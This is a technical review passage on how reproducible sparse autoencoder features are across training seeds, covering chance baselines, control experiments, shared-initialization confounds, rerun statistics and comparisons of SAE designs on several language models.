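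A researcher who plans to edit a model can run fewer output tests by first using tests that take less compute. Li suggests matching the latents, screening the pairs by layer error, and running the output test only for edits whose final effect matters. The researcher could instead accept a prediction when the cosine thresholds and the layer error agree, and run the output test only when they don't. In Li's settings, this would have required between 37 and 68 output tests instead of 2,560, but between 13 and 27 of the accepted predictions would have been wrong.

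## What agreement would chance produce, and how many reruns are enough?

A similarity score means little until we know the null, which is the score the same test would give two SAEs with nothing in common. For a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that the mean maximum cosine between reruns of the SAE eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the score of random dictionaries. Random dictionaries therefore score about 0.30, which would look like modest agreement if we assumed a baseline of zero.

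### The best of many random directions

Suppose we compare one latent's decoder direction with m random directions in d dimensions. Each cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, and for large d its distribution is close to normal. The probability that a given cosine exceeds t is then roughly exp(−dt²/2), so about m·exp(−dt²/2) of the m cosines will exceed t. The largest one should lie near the value of t at which this number falls to one:

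$$m\,e^{-d t^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}$$

For 16,384 latents in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, this gives 0.16. The formula runs slightly high (the average maximum is nearer 0.14), but it shows what matters:

| Dimensions d | Latents m | Rough chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2,048 | 0.35 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 0.19 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.16 |
| 768 | 65,536 | 0.17 |
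| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 |

The chance level depends heavily on the dimension and hardly at all on dictionary size. Liu derives a more exact formula for it that comes within 0.03 per cent of measured baselines for dimensions from 128 to 1,024.

Each similarity measure needs its own null. One-to-one matching lowers the chance average, because some latents aren't paired with their closest match. The absolute value in PW-MCC raises it a little, because a latent can then match either a direction or its opposite. For co-activation, chance depends on how often the latents fire and not on d.

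Liu reports scores as multiples of the null, which makes them hard to compare across models because the highest possible multiple depends on the null. Perfect agreement is 3.3 times chance when the null is 0.30, as it is for the arithmetic transformer, but nearly 8 times chance when the null is 0.13, a typical value for a few thousand latents in Pythia-410M's 1,024 dimensions. Pythia-410M's score of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance therefore doesn't necessarily mean better agreement than the arithmetic transformer's 2.44. It is clearer to report how far a score has moved from chance towards 1, which for the arithmetic transformer is (0.73 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 61 per cent.

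Random directions are a useful null for average scores but far too easy to beat for counts of latents shared at a cosine threshold of 0.7. In 768 dimensions, the probability that any of 16,384 random directions reaches a cosine of 0.7 with a given latent is below 10⁻⁷⁷, so almost any count of shared latents exceeds what this null predicts.

### Training can look finished too early

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML workshop, 2026) compares every stability score with a random-dictionary null for the same measure. In short training runs on stored activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5 per cent of the null. With a null of 0.16, for example, the score would be at most 0.162. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in firing and in function lagged behind.

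Liu found the same pattern in the arithmetic transformer, where reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 but agreement between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the right directions, because a large dictionary offers many ways to build the same vector. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an extreme case on synthetic data with known features, where SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the features. So if a researcher stops training when the loss flattens and then finds poor agreement between seeds, the SAEs may need more training.

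Stopping training early can also overstate agreement. When Liu used a common procedure that restarts dead latents during training, the mean maximum cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without the procedure. Measuring agreement at several points in training is safer.

### Why real activations need stricter nulls

Random directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but activations vary much more along some directions than others, and any SAE trained to reconstruct them will place its latents mostly along the high-variance directions. Two dictionaries can therefore look alike without sharing a single feature. If all the latents lay in a subspace of 100 dimensions instead of 768, the formula above would give a chance level of 0.44 instead of 0.16.

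Activations also have a mean that can be far from zero. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered activations from Pythia-160M and compared the cluster centres. The average pairwise cosine between centres was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean. For the image model DINOv2, the figures were 0.298 and −0.001. A nonzero mean shifts all the centres in the same direction, so an SAE whose decoder directions stay near them will get high cosines whatever it has learned. Subtracting the mean before training fixes this.

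### Four controls

Stricter nulls keep more of the real experiment and remove only the correspondence that the test is supposed to detect.

| Control | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random or rotated dictionary | Size and dimension; with rotation, also the angles within the dictionary | Any dictionary of this shape would agree this well |
| Matches shuffled among trained latents | Both trained SAEs | Any two trained latents would pass |
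| SAE trained on surrogate data | The covariance of the activations | The main directions of variation are enough |
| SAE trained on a random transformer | The architecture, the texts and the SAE recipe | The language model's training made no difference |

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, then rotated one dictionary at random as a rigid whole. This preserves the dictionary's clusters and near-duplicates but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No rotated pair reached 0.7. However, the rotation also turns the dictionary away from the directions in which the activations are concentrated, so this control can't show how much agreement those directions produce.

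Lim and colleagues also used a null to choose a threshold. At k = 256 (256 active latents per token), hardly any latents had a match above 0.7, so they tested whether 0.7 was too strict. They computed each latent's maximum similarity to several random latents and took the 95th percentile of these maxima as the new threshold. The share of latents with a match rose from 1.0–4.4 per cent to 12.6–15 per cent, still far below the 66–84 per cent at smaller k. The new threshold is probably lenient, because the best match among several random latents is usually lower than the best among 8,192. This strengthens their conclusion that the threshold doesn't explain the low agreement at k = 256.

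In his tests on vision models, Li made a third kind of random dictionary by freezing the decoder directions at their random starting values and training only the encoder and the biases. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed his output test. These SAEs also had more active latents than normal SAEs (1,177 per token against 552 at layer 6 of DINOv2), so the decoder directions weren't the only difference.

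Other measures of SAE quality may not detect frozen parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with baselines that freeze either the directions or the activation patterns at random values. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability (compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs), 0.69 on probing (compared with 0.72) and 0.73 on causal editing (compared with 0.72). Good scores on these measures therefore can't replace a recurrence test.

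Li also kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, giving each latent the match of another latent from the same SAE. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed the output test, while 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 true pairs passed in the three settings. So the passes were not due to something that all trained latents have in common.

This shuffled control is too easy to beat if the comparison uses the same measure that was used to match the latents. A latent's match is the best of thousands of candidates, while its shuffled partner is arbitrary, so the match will have a higher cosine similarity even between random dictionaries. The comparison is fair only if it uses another measure, such as firing or effect on the output, or if the researcher repeats the whole search under the null hypothesis.

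Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the firing strengths of matched latents. They also tried harder comparisons, pairing each latent with its second-best match, its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, and a random latent that fired equally often. The median correlation was at most 0.03 in each case. The second-best match is the most informative of these because it shows that pointing in roughly the right direction wasn't enough to produce correlated firing strengths.

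Another way to estimate chance agreement is to train SAEs on surrogate data. These are artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance as the real ones but none of the sparse structure that an SAE is meant to find. When Li matched latents from normal SAEs with latents from surrogate SAEs, none of 2,560 pairs passed in the SigLIP setting and one passed in the half-width DINOv2 setting. Li trained no surrogate SAEs for layer 6 of DINOv2, where true matches did worst.

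One would also have to compare two surrogate SAEs with each other to find out how much agreement between reruns comes from covariance alone. If they agreed nearly as well as two normal SAEs do, the agreement between the normal ones would not be evidence of features.

### SAEs trained on a random transformer

The strictest of the four controls replaces the language model with an untrained copy. Text is itself sparse, since each word appears rarely, and even a random network turns the same token into related vectors each time. An SAE could therefore find "features" in the untrained copy that don't depend on the language model's training.

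Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One version used the weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random ones of similar size, but only one of these also replaced the token embeddings. A language model then wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE and used them to predict where the latents fired. For the largest model, the prediction scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

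In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas in the random models they mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference, because a latent that fires on a single word is easy to explain and the explanation is easy to check.

Gerasimov and colleagues applied the recurrence test to the same problem. They trained SAEs with many seeds on a normal GPT-2 and, as a control, on a randomly initialised one, using the same settings. They call the control a "dead salmon" baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. They counted a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of reruns. With the trained model, a large share of latents were stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. With the random model,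 that share fell sharply and most latents were unstable, although their explanations could still get high scores.

This is good evidence that recurrence depends on something the language model has learned, but it doesn't show that the stable latents reflect computation in the layers. The trained GPT-2 also has trained embeddings, which already place related words near each other. Running the recurrence test on a model with trained embeddings and random layers, like one of Heap's versions, would help to separate the effect of the embeddings from that of the layers.

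### The hidden shared seed

None of these controls detects a shared starting point, such as the single seed that Paulo and Belrose reported for Gemma Scope. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) say they drew the decoder directions at random, scaled them to length one and copied them into the encoder, but they don't mention the seed when describing this step.

Two SAEs of the same shape and seed can thus begin with identical dictionaries, and every latent has a perfect match before training starts. Some of this similarity survives even if training pushes the two SAEs in unrelated directions. Suppose that each copy of a latent ends up with cosine c to their common start. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated changes are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the copies is about

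$$\langle d_i, d'_i \rangle \approx c^2$$

The pair's cosine similarity is at least 0.7 whenever c is at least 0.84, so each copy can turn up to 33 degrees from its start, in an unrelated direction, and the pair will still count as a match. Latents that rarely fire are the most likely to stay close to their start, because they receive little training signal. These latents could seriously distort a result. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained with k = 256, 69 per cent of the latents were dead, and many of them might have passed as recurring features if the runs had shared a seed.

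If the seeds of a published collection are unknown, readers can check whether two SAEs shared an initialization by matching their latents one-to-one and counting the pairs in which both latents have the same position in their dictionaries. If the SAEs were initialized independently, the expected count is one, whatever the dictionary size. If hundreds of pairs share a position, the SAEs almost certainly had the same initialization.

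The design of an SAE can also give different runs a shared start. In archetypal SAEs, each decoder direction is a weighted average of fixed cluster centres from the data. Earlier work reported that archetypal SAEs are unusually stable, but Brzozowski and Chung point out that the clustering gave the same centres every time, so the distance between the decoders was zero before training. When they gave archetypal SAEs random starts on Pythia-160M, the average cosine distance to the nearest latent was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. They recommend plotting this distance throughout training. Only a distance that starts high and then falls shows that training on the data moves different runs towards the same dictionary.

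The order of the training data is a milder form of the same problem. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept it the same for every SAE. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes seeds easier to match, but they did not test whether stability survives a new order. A recurrence rate from such a study is best read as the rate when only the starting weights change.

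### How many reruns does one latent need?

With several reruns, one can estimate how reliably each latent comes back. Gerasimov and colleagues choose one SAE as the anchor and compare it with N others trained from different seeds. If latent i of the anchor has a match above the threshold in X_i of them, its estimated reappearance rate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N}$$

If the seeds are independent, X_i has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p_i. Their main experiment used 96 SAEs, so N was 95.

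The usual margin of error, 1.96 times √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), is unreliable when the observed rate p̂ is near 0 or 1. For a latent found in 4 of 4 reruns, the margin is zero, which would imply that the latent always recurs. A one-sided bound on the true rate is better. A latent with rate p appears in all N reruns with probability pᴺ, and setting this to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent lower bound of 0.05^(1/N), or 0.47 for 4 of 4. By symmetry, the upper bound for a latent found in none of 4 reruns is 0.53.

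| Reruns N | Found in all: rate is at least | Found in none: rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 29 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Four reruns cannot establish that a latent recurs even half the time, and supporting a rate of 95 per cent takes 59 matches in a row. Even with 95 reruns, latents near a cut-off remain uncertain. Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as stable if it matches in at least 91 of 95 reruns, but with 91 matches the lower bound on its recurrence rate is about 91 per cent.

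These bounds apply to a latent chosen in advance. A search of the whole dictionary for latents that appear in every rerun will also find some that did so by chance. Of 10,000 latents that each have a 50% chance of appearing in any given rerun, about 625 will appear in all four of four reruns. Selecting latents with one group of reruns and estimating their rates with another solves this problem.

If the threshold is the 95th percentile of the null distribution, a latent with no real counterpart has a 5 per cent chance of a false match in each rerun. Over 95 independent reruns, it will almost certainly have at least one. "Found in at least one other SAE" therefore becomes a weaker claim as the number of reruns grows, unless the threshold is strict.

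Fewer reruns may be enough for a claim about latents in general. Lim and colleagues labelled latents as stable or unstable with only two reruns per anchor, then tried to predict the labels from properties of a single SAE. In a check with four reruns, the score of their best single predictor rose from 0.812 to 0.857, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. We would expect this if two reruns had mislabelled some latents but still captured the overall pattern. Averages over a whole dictionary are steadier still, because errors on individual latents partly cancel out. At layer 6 of DINOv2, Li's pass rate ranged from 11 to 15 per cent, depending on which of the five SAEs supplied the original latents.

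### Pairs that share an SAE

Five SAEs can be compared in 10 pairs and nine in 36, but these comparisons are not independent. In Paulo and Belrose's nine-SAE study, each SAE belongs to eight pairs, so one bad training run would lower eight scores.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the score for SAEs a and b is an overall mean plus a contribution from each SAE and some noise specific to the pair:

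$$s_{ab} = \mu + u_a + u_b + e_{ab}$$

With n SAEs, the variance of the average over all pairs is

$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}$$

where σ_u² and σ_e² are the variances of the SAE contributions and the noise. The noise term shrinks with the number of pairs, but the SAE term shrinks only with the number of SAEs. If most of the variation comes from the SAEs, treating the pairs as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(n − 1), or 2.8 for nine SAEs.

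One remedy is to leave out each SAE in turn, together with all its pairs, and see how much the average changes. Another is to use only pairs that share no SAE, so that ten SAEs give five independent scores, although this discards most of the comparisons. Resampling latents doesn't solve the problem, because the trained SAEs stay fixed. Li's intervals come from resampling 640 latents while keeping all the pairs of each latent together. This correctly handles the dependence between those pairs, but the intervals show how the result would vary with other latents from the same SAEs, not with new seeds.

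## How many features come back when only the SAE's seed changes?

Retraining an SAE on the same activations from new starting weights recovers anywhere from under a third to over nine tenths of its latents. Early studies found the most agreement. In *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs from two seeds by their mean maximum cosine similarity, and Leask and colleagues made a similar check. According to Paulo and Belrose, both teams found that more than 90 per cent of latents recurred on GPT-2. Both teams used fairly small ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Later studies with larger dictionaries and newer sparsity rules have mostly reported less agreement.

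### The main studies

Paulo and Belrose first trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They used 8 billion tokens from the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. The SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents under their strict criterion, which required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, a model about 50 times larger, the figure was 30 per cent. Both figures appeared in their January 2025 preprint and are unchanged in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

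They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of a match in each rerun, only about 1 per cent would go unmatched in all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So largely the same latents go unmatched each time. The unmatched share fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would never have a match, though nine SAEs are not many for such an extrapolation.

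Gerasimov and colleagues measured this unevenness with the 96 SAEs described earlier, which were TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64, trained on 1 billion tokens of web text from the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of reruns. About 52 per cent of latents were stable (found in at least 95 per cent of reruns) and 10 per cent were unstable (found in at most 5 per cent). The remaining 38 per cent must reappear in about 60 per cent of reruns on average to produce the overall figure of 75 per cent.

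Song and colleagues are the most optimistic, concluding that high consistency is attainable with careful choices of design and training. They trained seven kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens and scored them by PW-MCC, the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. TopK SAEs reached 0.82 on Pythia-160M (layer 8, 16,384 latents, three seeds) and 0.79 on Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters (layer 12, 65,536 latents, two seeds). For each kind of SAE, they tried six sparsity settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so an SAE with sparsity chosen for other reasons would probably score lower.

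### Why the figures differ

The three headline figures measure different things. The 75 per cent from GPT-2 is the average share of one SAE's latents that have a match in one other SAE, so it is the figure to compare with the 42 per cent from Pythia. The 52 per cent is the share that have a match in nearly every rerun, which is a stricter standard. The 0.82 is an average cosine rather than a share of latents.

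Part of the remaining gap probably arises because Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder rows to agree, which can only lower their count. The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching hardly matters here. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, the old and new sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 per cent.

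Both teams trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on versions of Pythia-160M, which allows a closer comparison. In the residual stream at layer 7, Gerasimov and colleagues found 57 per cent of latents stable. Each stable latent matches in at least 95 per cent of reruns, so two of their SAEs must share at least 54 per cent of their latents on average. That is well above Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, even though Paulo and Belrose trained on eight times as many tokens. Model size and dictionary size can't explain the difference, but the encoder criterion, the use of an MLP output instead of the residual stream, or a different k might.

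**Width.** Paulo and Belrose found that overlap on Pythia fell steadily as they added latents, and they conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with increasing scale. The larger survey by Gerasimov and colleagues gives a more mixed picture. These are their results when the dictionary grows fourfold:

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
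|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
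| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine settings, though sometimes by very little, and the unstable share rose in only five. At layer 4 of both GPT-2 and Pythia, the wider dictionary was clearly more repeatable. At layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share jumped from under 10 per cent at 32,768 latents to 47 per cent at 65,536, which is out of line with everything else in the table. A large number of dead latents could cause such a jump, since a latent that never fires stays near its random starting direction and has no match.

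Differences of a few percentage points in this table probably mean little. The stable share for GPT-2 at layer 7 with 16,384 latents is 44.7 per cent here, but it was 52.2 per cent in the main experiment, which used the same model, layer and width. Gerasimov and colleagues don't explain the difference.

**Model and layer.** The Llama SAEs could be less repeatable because the model is larger, because the SAEs are wider, or both. Paulo and Belrose kept the ratio of latents to dimensions roughly constant across models, which made their Llama SAEs four times as wide as their Pythia SAEs, so the two effects can't be separated. In the table above, Gemma-2 has more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 or Pythia, yet at 16,384 latents its stable share is higher at every layer tested than at any layer of the smaller models.

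Depth has a clearer effect, at least in some models. In GPT-2, the unstable share falls from 22 per cent at layer 4 to 3 per cent at layer 10, and in Gemma-2 it falls from 4 per cent at layer 7 to 0.5 per cent at layer 18. In Pythia's MLPs, however, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap was almost constant through the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one. The effect of activation type also varies by model. MLP latents overlapped more than residual-stream latents in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small open model, but not in Pythia.

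**Sparsity.** The number of active latents per token (k) has a more consistent effect, with a smaller share of features recurring as k rises. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62 to 50 per cent and the unstable share rose from 5 to 12 per cent. Paulo and Belrose also saw overlap fall with larger k on Pythia. The collapse that Lim and colleagues found at k = 256 is an extreme case of the same trend.

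A smaller k doesn't always help, however. Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640. On Pythia, TopK SAEs were most consistent at k = 20, the lowest value, but on Gemma they were most consistent at k = 80 and less so at 20 and 40. An experiment with synthetic data suggests why there might be a best value. Each data point mixed 8 of 40 planted directions, and the SAEs recovered these directions best with k = 8. Recovery fell off sharply for smaller k, since the SAE then has to merge or ignore some directions, and more gently for larger k. Nobody knows the corresponding number for a language model, so Song and colleagues suggest trying several values of k, watching how PW-MCC changes, and choosing a slightly high k over a low one if in doubt.

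### The dispute over TopK

TopK SAEs are the most repeatable kind in one study and among the least repeatable in two others. Paulo and Belrose compared designs on GPT-2 and found that ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs (which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly), both trained with an L1 penalty, overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs more repeatable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. With about 62 active latents per token, 81 per cent of ReLU latents were stable and 0.3 per cent unstable, compared with 52 and 10 per cent for TopK at k = 64. Changing the cosine threshold changed these shares but not how the designs ranked.

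Song and colleagues report nearly the opposite order. Their table of PW-MCC scores, with the sparsity setting that gave each score, looks like this:

| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Setting | Gemma-2-2B | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | k = 20 | 0.79 | k = 80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | k = 20 | 0.74 | k = 80 |
| Gated | 0.74 | penalty 0.06 | 0.70 | penalty 0.04 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | k = 20 | 0.58 | k = 80 |
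| P-Anneal | 0.61 | penalty 0.025 | 0.57 | penalty 0.025 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | target of 40 active latents | 0.74 | target of 40 active latents |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | penalty 0.06 | 0.57 | penalty 0.03 |

(A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents that must each reconstruct the activation on their own, and P-Anneal changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.)

The most likely explanation is dead latents. Song and colleagues found many latents in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia that rarely or never fired, and these pulled the average down. Suppose half of a dictionary is dead and matches at about the chance level of 0.1, while the other half matches as well as the TopK latents do, at 0.82. The PW-MCC is then 0.46, almost exactly the ReLU score on Pythia. The low score is therefore compatible with very repeatable live latents, though this example doesn't prove that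 half of the ReLU latents were dead.

The ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 can't have had this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues count every latent in the dictionary, and a dead latent left near its random start would count as unstable. Only 0.3 per cent of latents were unstable, so hardly any can have been dead in this way. This may be because their training loss includes a term that revives dead latents. The ReLU SAEs that the two teams compared with TopK SAEs therefore appear to have been in very different condition.

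Tuning also favoured TopK somewhat in Song's comparison. The k = 20 chosen for Pythia is very sparse, and sparser TopK SAEs tend to agree more across seeds. The best ReLU setting on Pythia was the strongest penalty tried, so a stronger one might have done better. But TopK's sparsity can't explain the whole reversal, because on GPT-2 TopK with k = 32 had fewer stable latents (62 per cent) than the less sparse ReLU SAE with 91 active latents (76 per cent).

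Song's team also has a theoretical argument for TopK, a uniqueness result that applies to SAEs with exactly k active latents. In a small synthetic test with 16 planted directions in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs, which had reached 0.72 earlier in training. However, k equalled the true number of active directions in that test, an advantage nobody can arrange on a language model. By contrast, Paulo and Belrose suggest in the ICLR version of their paper that the sudden jumps in the TopK function may make training more dependent on the starting weights.

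On balance, the evidence supports Song's claim that TopK SAEs can be highly consistent, but not the stronger claim that they are more consistent than ReLU SAEs. Song and colleagues say they don't consider TopK the best design in every respect. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia but 0.74 on Gemma, so a ranking on one model is weak evidence of how consistent a design is in general. A fairer test would compare the designs on the same model and compute PW-MCC over live latents only.

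### What stability costs

Researchers moved away from ReLU SAEs, despite their repeatability, mainly because other types reconstruct activations better. Gerasimov and colleagues report both stability and reconstruction for all their SAE types on GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents. They measure reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

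| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
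| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With just over 60 active latents, the ReLU SAE leaves 16.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, about one and a half times as much as TopK. The trade-off also holds within the TopK rows, where every increase in k improves reconstruction and lowers stability. HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k, falls in between. TopK and BatchTopK have almost identical results, so it seems to make no difference whether the SAE picks its active latents token by token or across a batch.

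At similar reconstruction, the more stable SAEs use more active latents per token. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and has more stable latents. The difference in active latents is smaller for JumpReLU. At 90.2 per cent of variance explained, 60 per cent of its latents are stable and 93 are active per token, compared with 50 per cent and 80 for TopK. JumpReLU would be the better choice in this setting for a researcher who doesn't mind the extra 13 active latents.

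These comparisons help explain why Song and colleagues saw no strong trade-off between reconstruction and consistency. They noticed that SAE types with similar reconstruction could differ a lot in PW-MCC, and the GPT-2 table also shows this. The trade-off appears when one design becomes less sparse, or when a researcher switches to ReLU at the same sparsity, but it doesn't hold across all designs.

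Changing the reconstruction loss can also make features more stable. The usual squared error gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Gerasimov and colleagues reweighted the error to give lower-variance directions more influence. This could reduce the share of unstable features, but explained variance fell substantially.

They had more success combining SAEs. They pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They used these as the starting weights of a new SAE, which they trained on only about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. Results on other benchmarks were mixed but close. For example, the score for finding a labelled concept in a single latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, while a score for removing one concept without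 disturbing others fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

So a dictionary of mostly repeatable latents can reconstruct GPT-2's activations well. But the researchers chose these latents because they had matches in other SAEs, so the result doesn't show that training finds such a dictionary by itself. Some of the latents became less repeatable during the brief training that followed. The method also requires training several SAEs to obtain one, although a modest number was enough to make most of the latents repeatable.

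### How much training data is enough?

All three teams found that agreement between seeds improves with training. Song's BatchTopK SAEs were still improving at the end of their 500 million tokens, so their scores may understate what that design can reach. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the longest, running their main type of SAE on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share dropped early in training and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, falling only about 2 percentage points between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. The stable share was still growing at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

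Shorter training runs can look much better than they are. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations and matched each one to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the criterion of Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the share of latents that matched the reference:

| Model | SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
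|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

As in Liu's arithmetic transformer, reconstruction quality barely reflected the difference. Ghosh and colleagues measured it by feeding the SAE's reconstruction back into the language model and checking how well the model still predicted the next token. On their scale, 1 means as well as the original model and 0 means as badly as with the activation set to zero. On Gemma, the BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored on average 0.007 below the reference, and those trained on 50 million scored 0.002 below.

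Most latents had a recognisable partner well before the two became similar. For the BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million activations from Qwen3-8B, encoder and decoder matching gave the same partner for 85 per cent of latents. But only 49 per cent of latents also had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.5, and 18 per cent had both above 0.7. A strict threshold therefore makes these dictionaries look more different than they are, though two latents with a cosine of 0.4 are hardly the same feature.

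These percentages are not reliable as recurrence rates because they compare a short run with a long one, so they don't measure how well two short runs would agree with each other. The comparison also doesn't establish the highest score we could expect. If two SAEs trained on the full 500 million activations from different seeds shared only 40 per cent of their latents, 29 per cent would be quite close to the best possible score.

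The SAEs may also have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs from their ReLU SAEs on Gemma, and in two of them both latents have the same position in their dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). Such matches would be very rare if the SAEs had started from independent weights, and a shared seed could explain some of the high ReLU figures at 5 million activations. It would not easily explain why the match rates rise with more data, since longer training usually takes an SAE further from its starting weights. The upward trend is therefore more trustworthy than the individual percentages.

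It is also unclear whether too little data or too little training hurt matching in the short runs. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimization steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. At 2,048 activations per step, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps, whereas the reference takes 244,000. If the short runs stopped that early, some of their latents were still changing, and repeated passes over the same small sample might have produced better matches.

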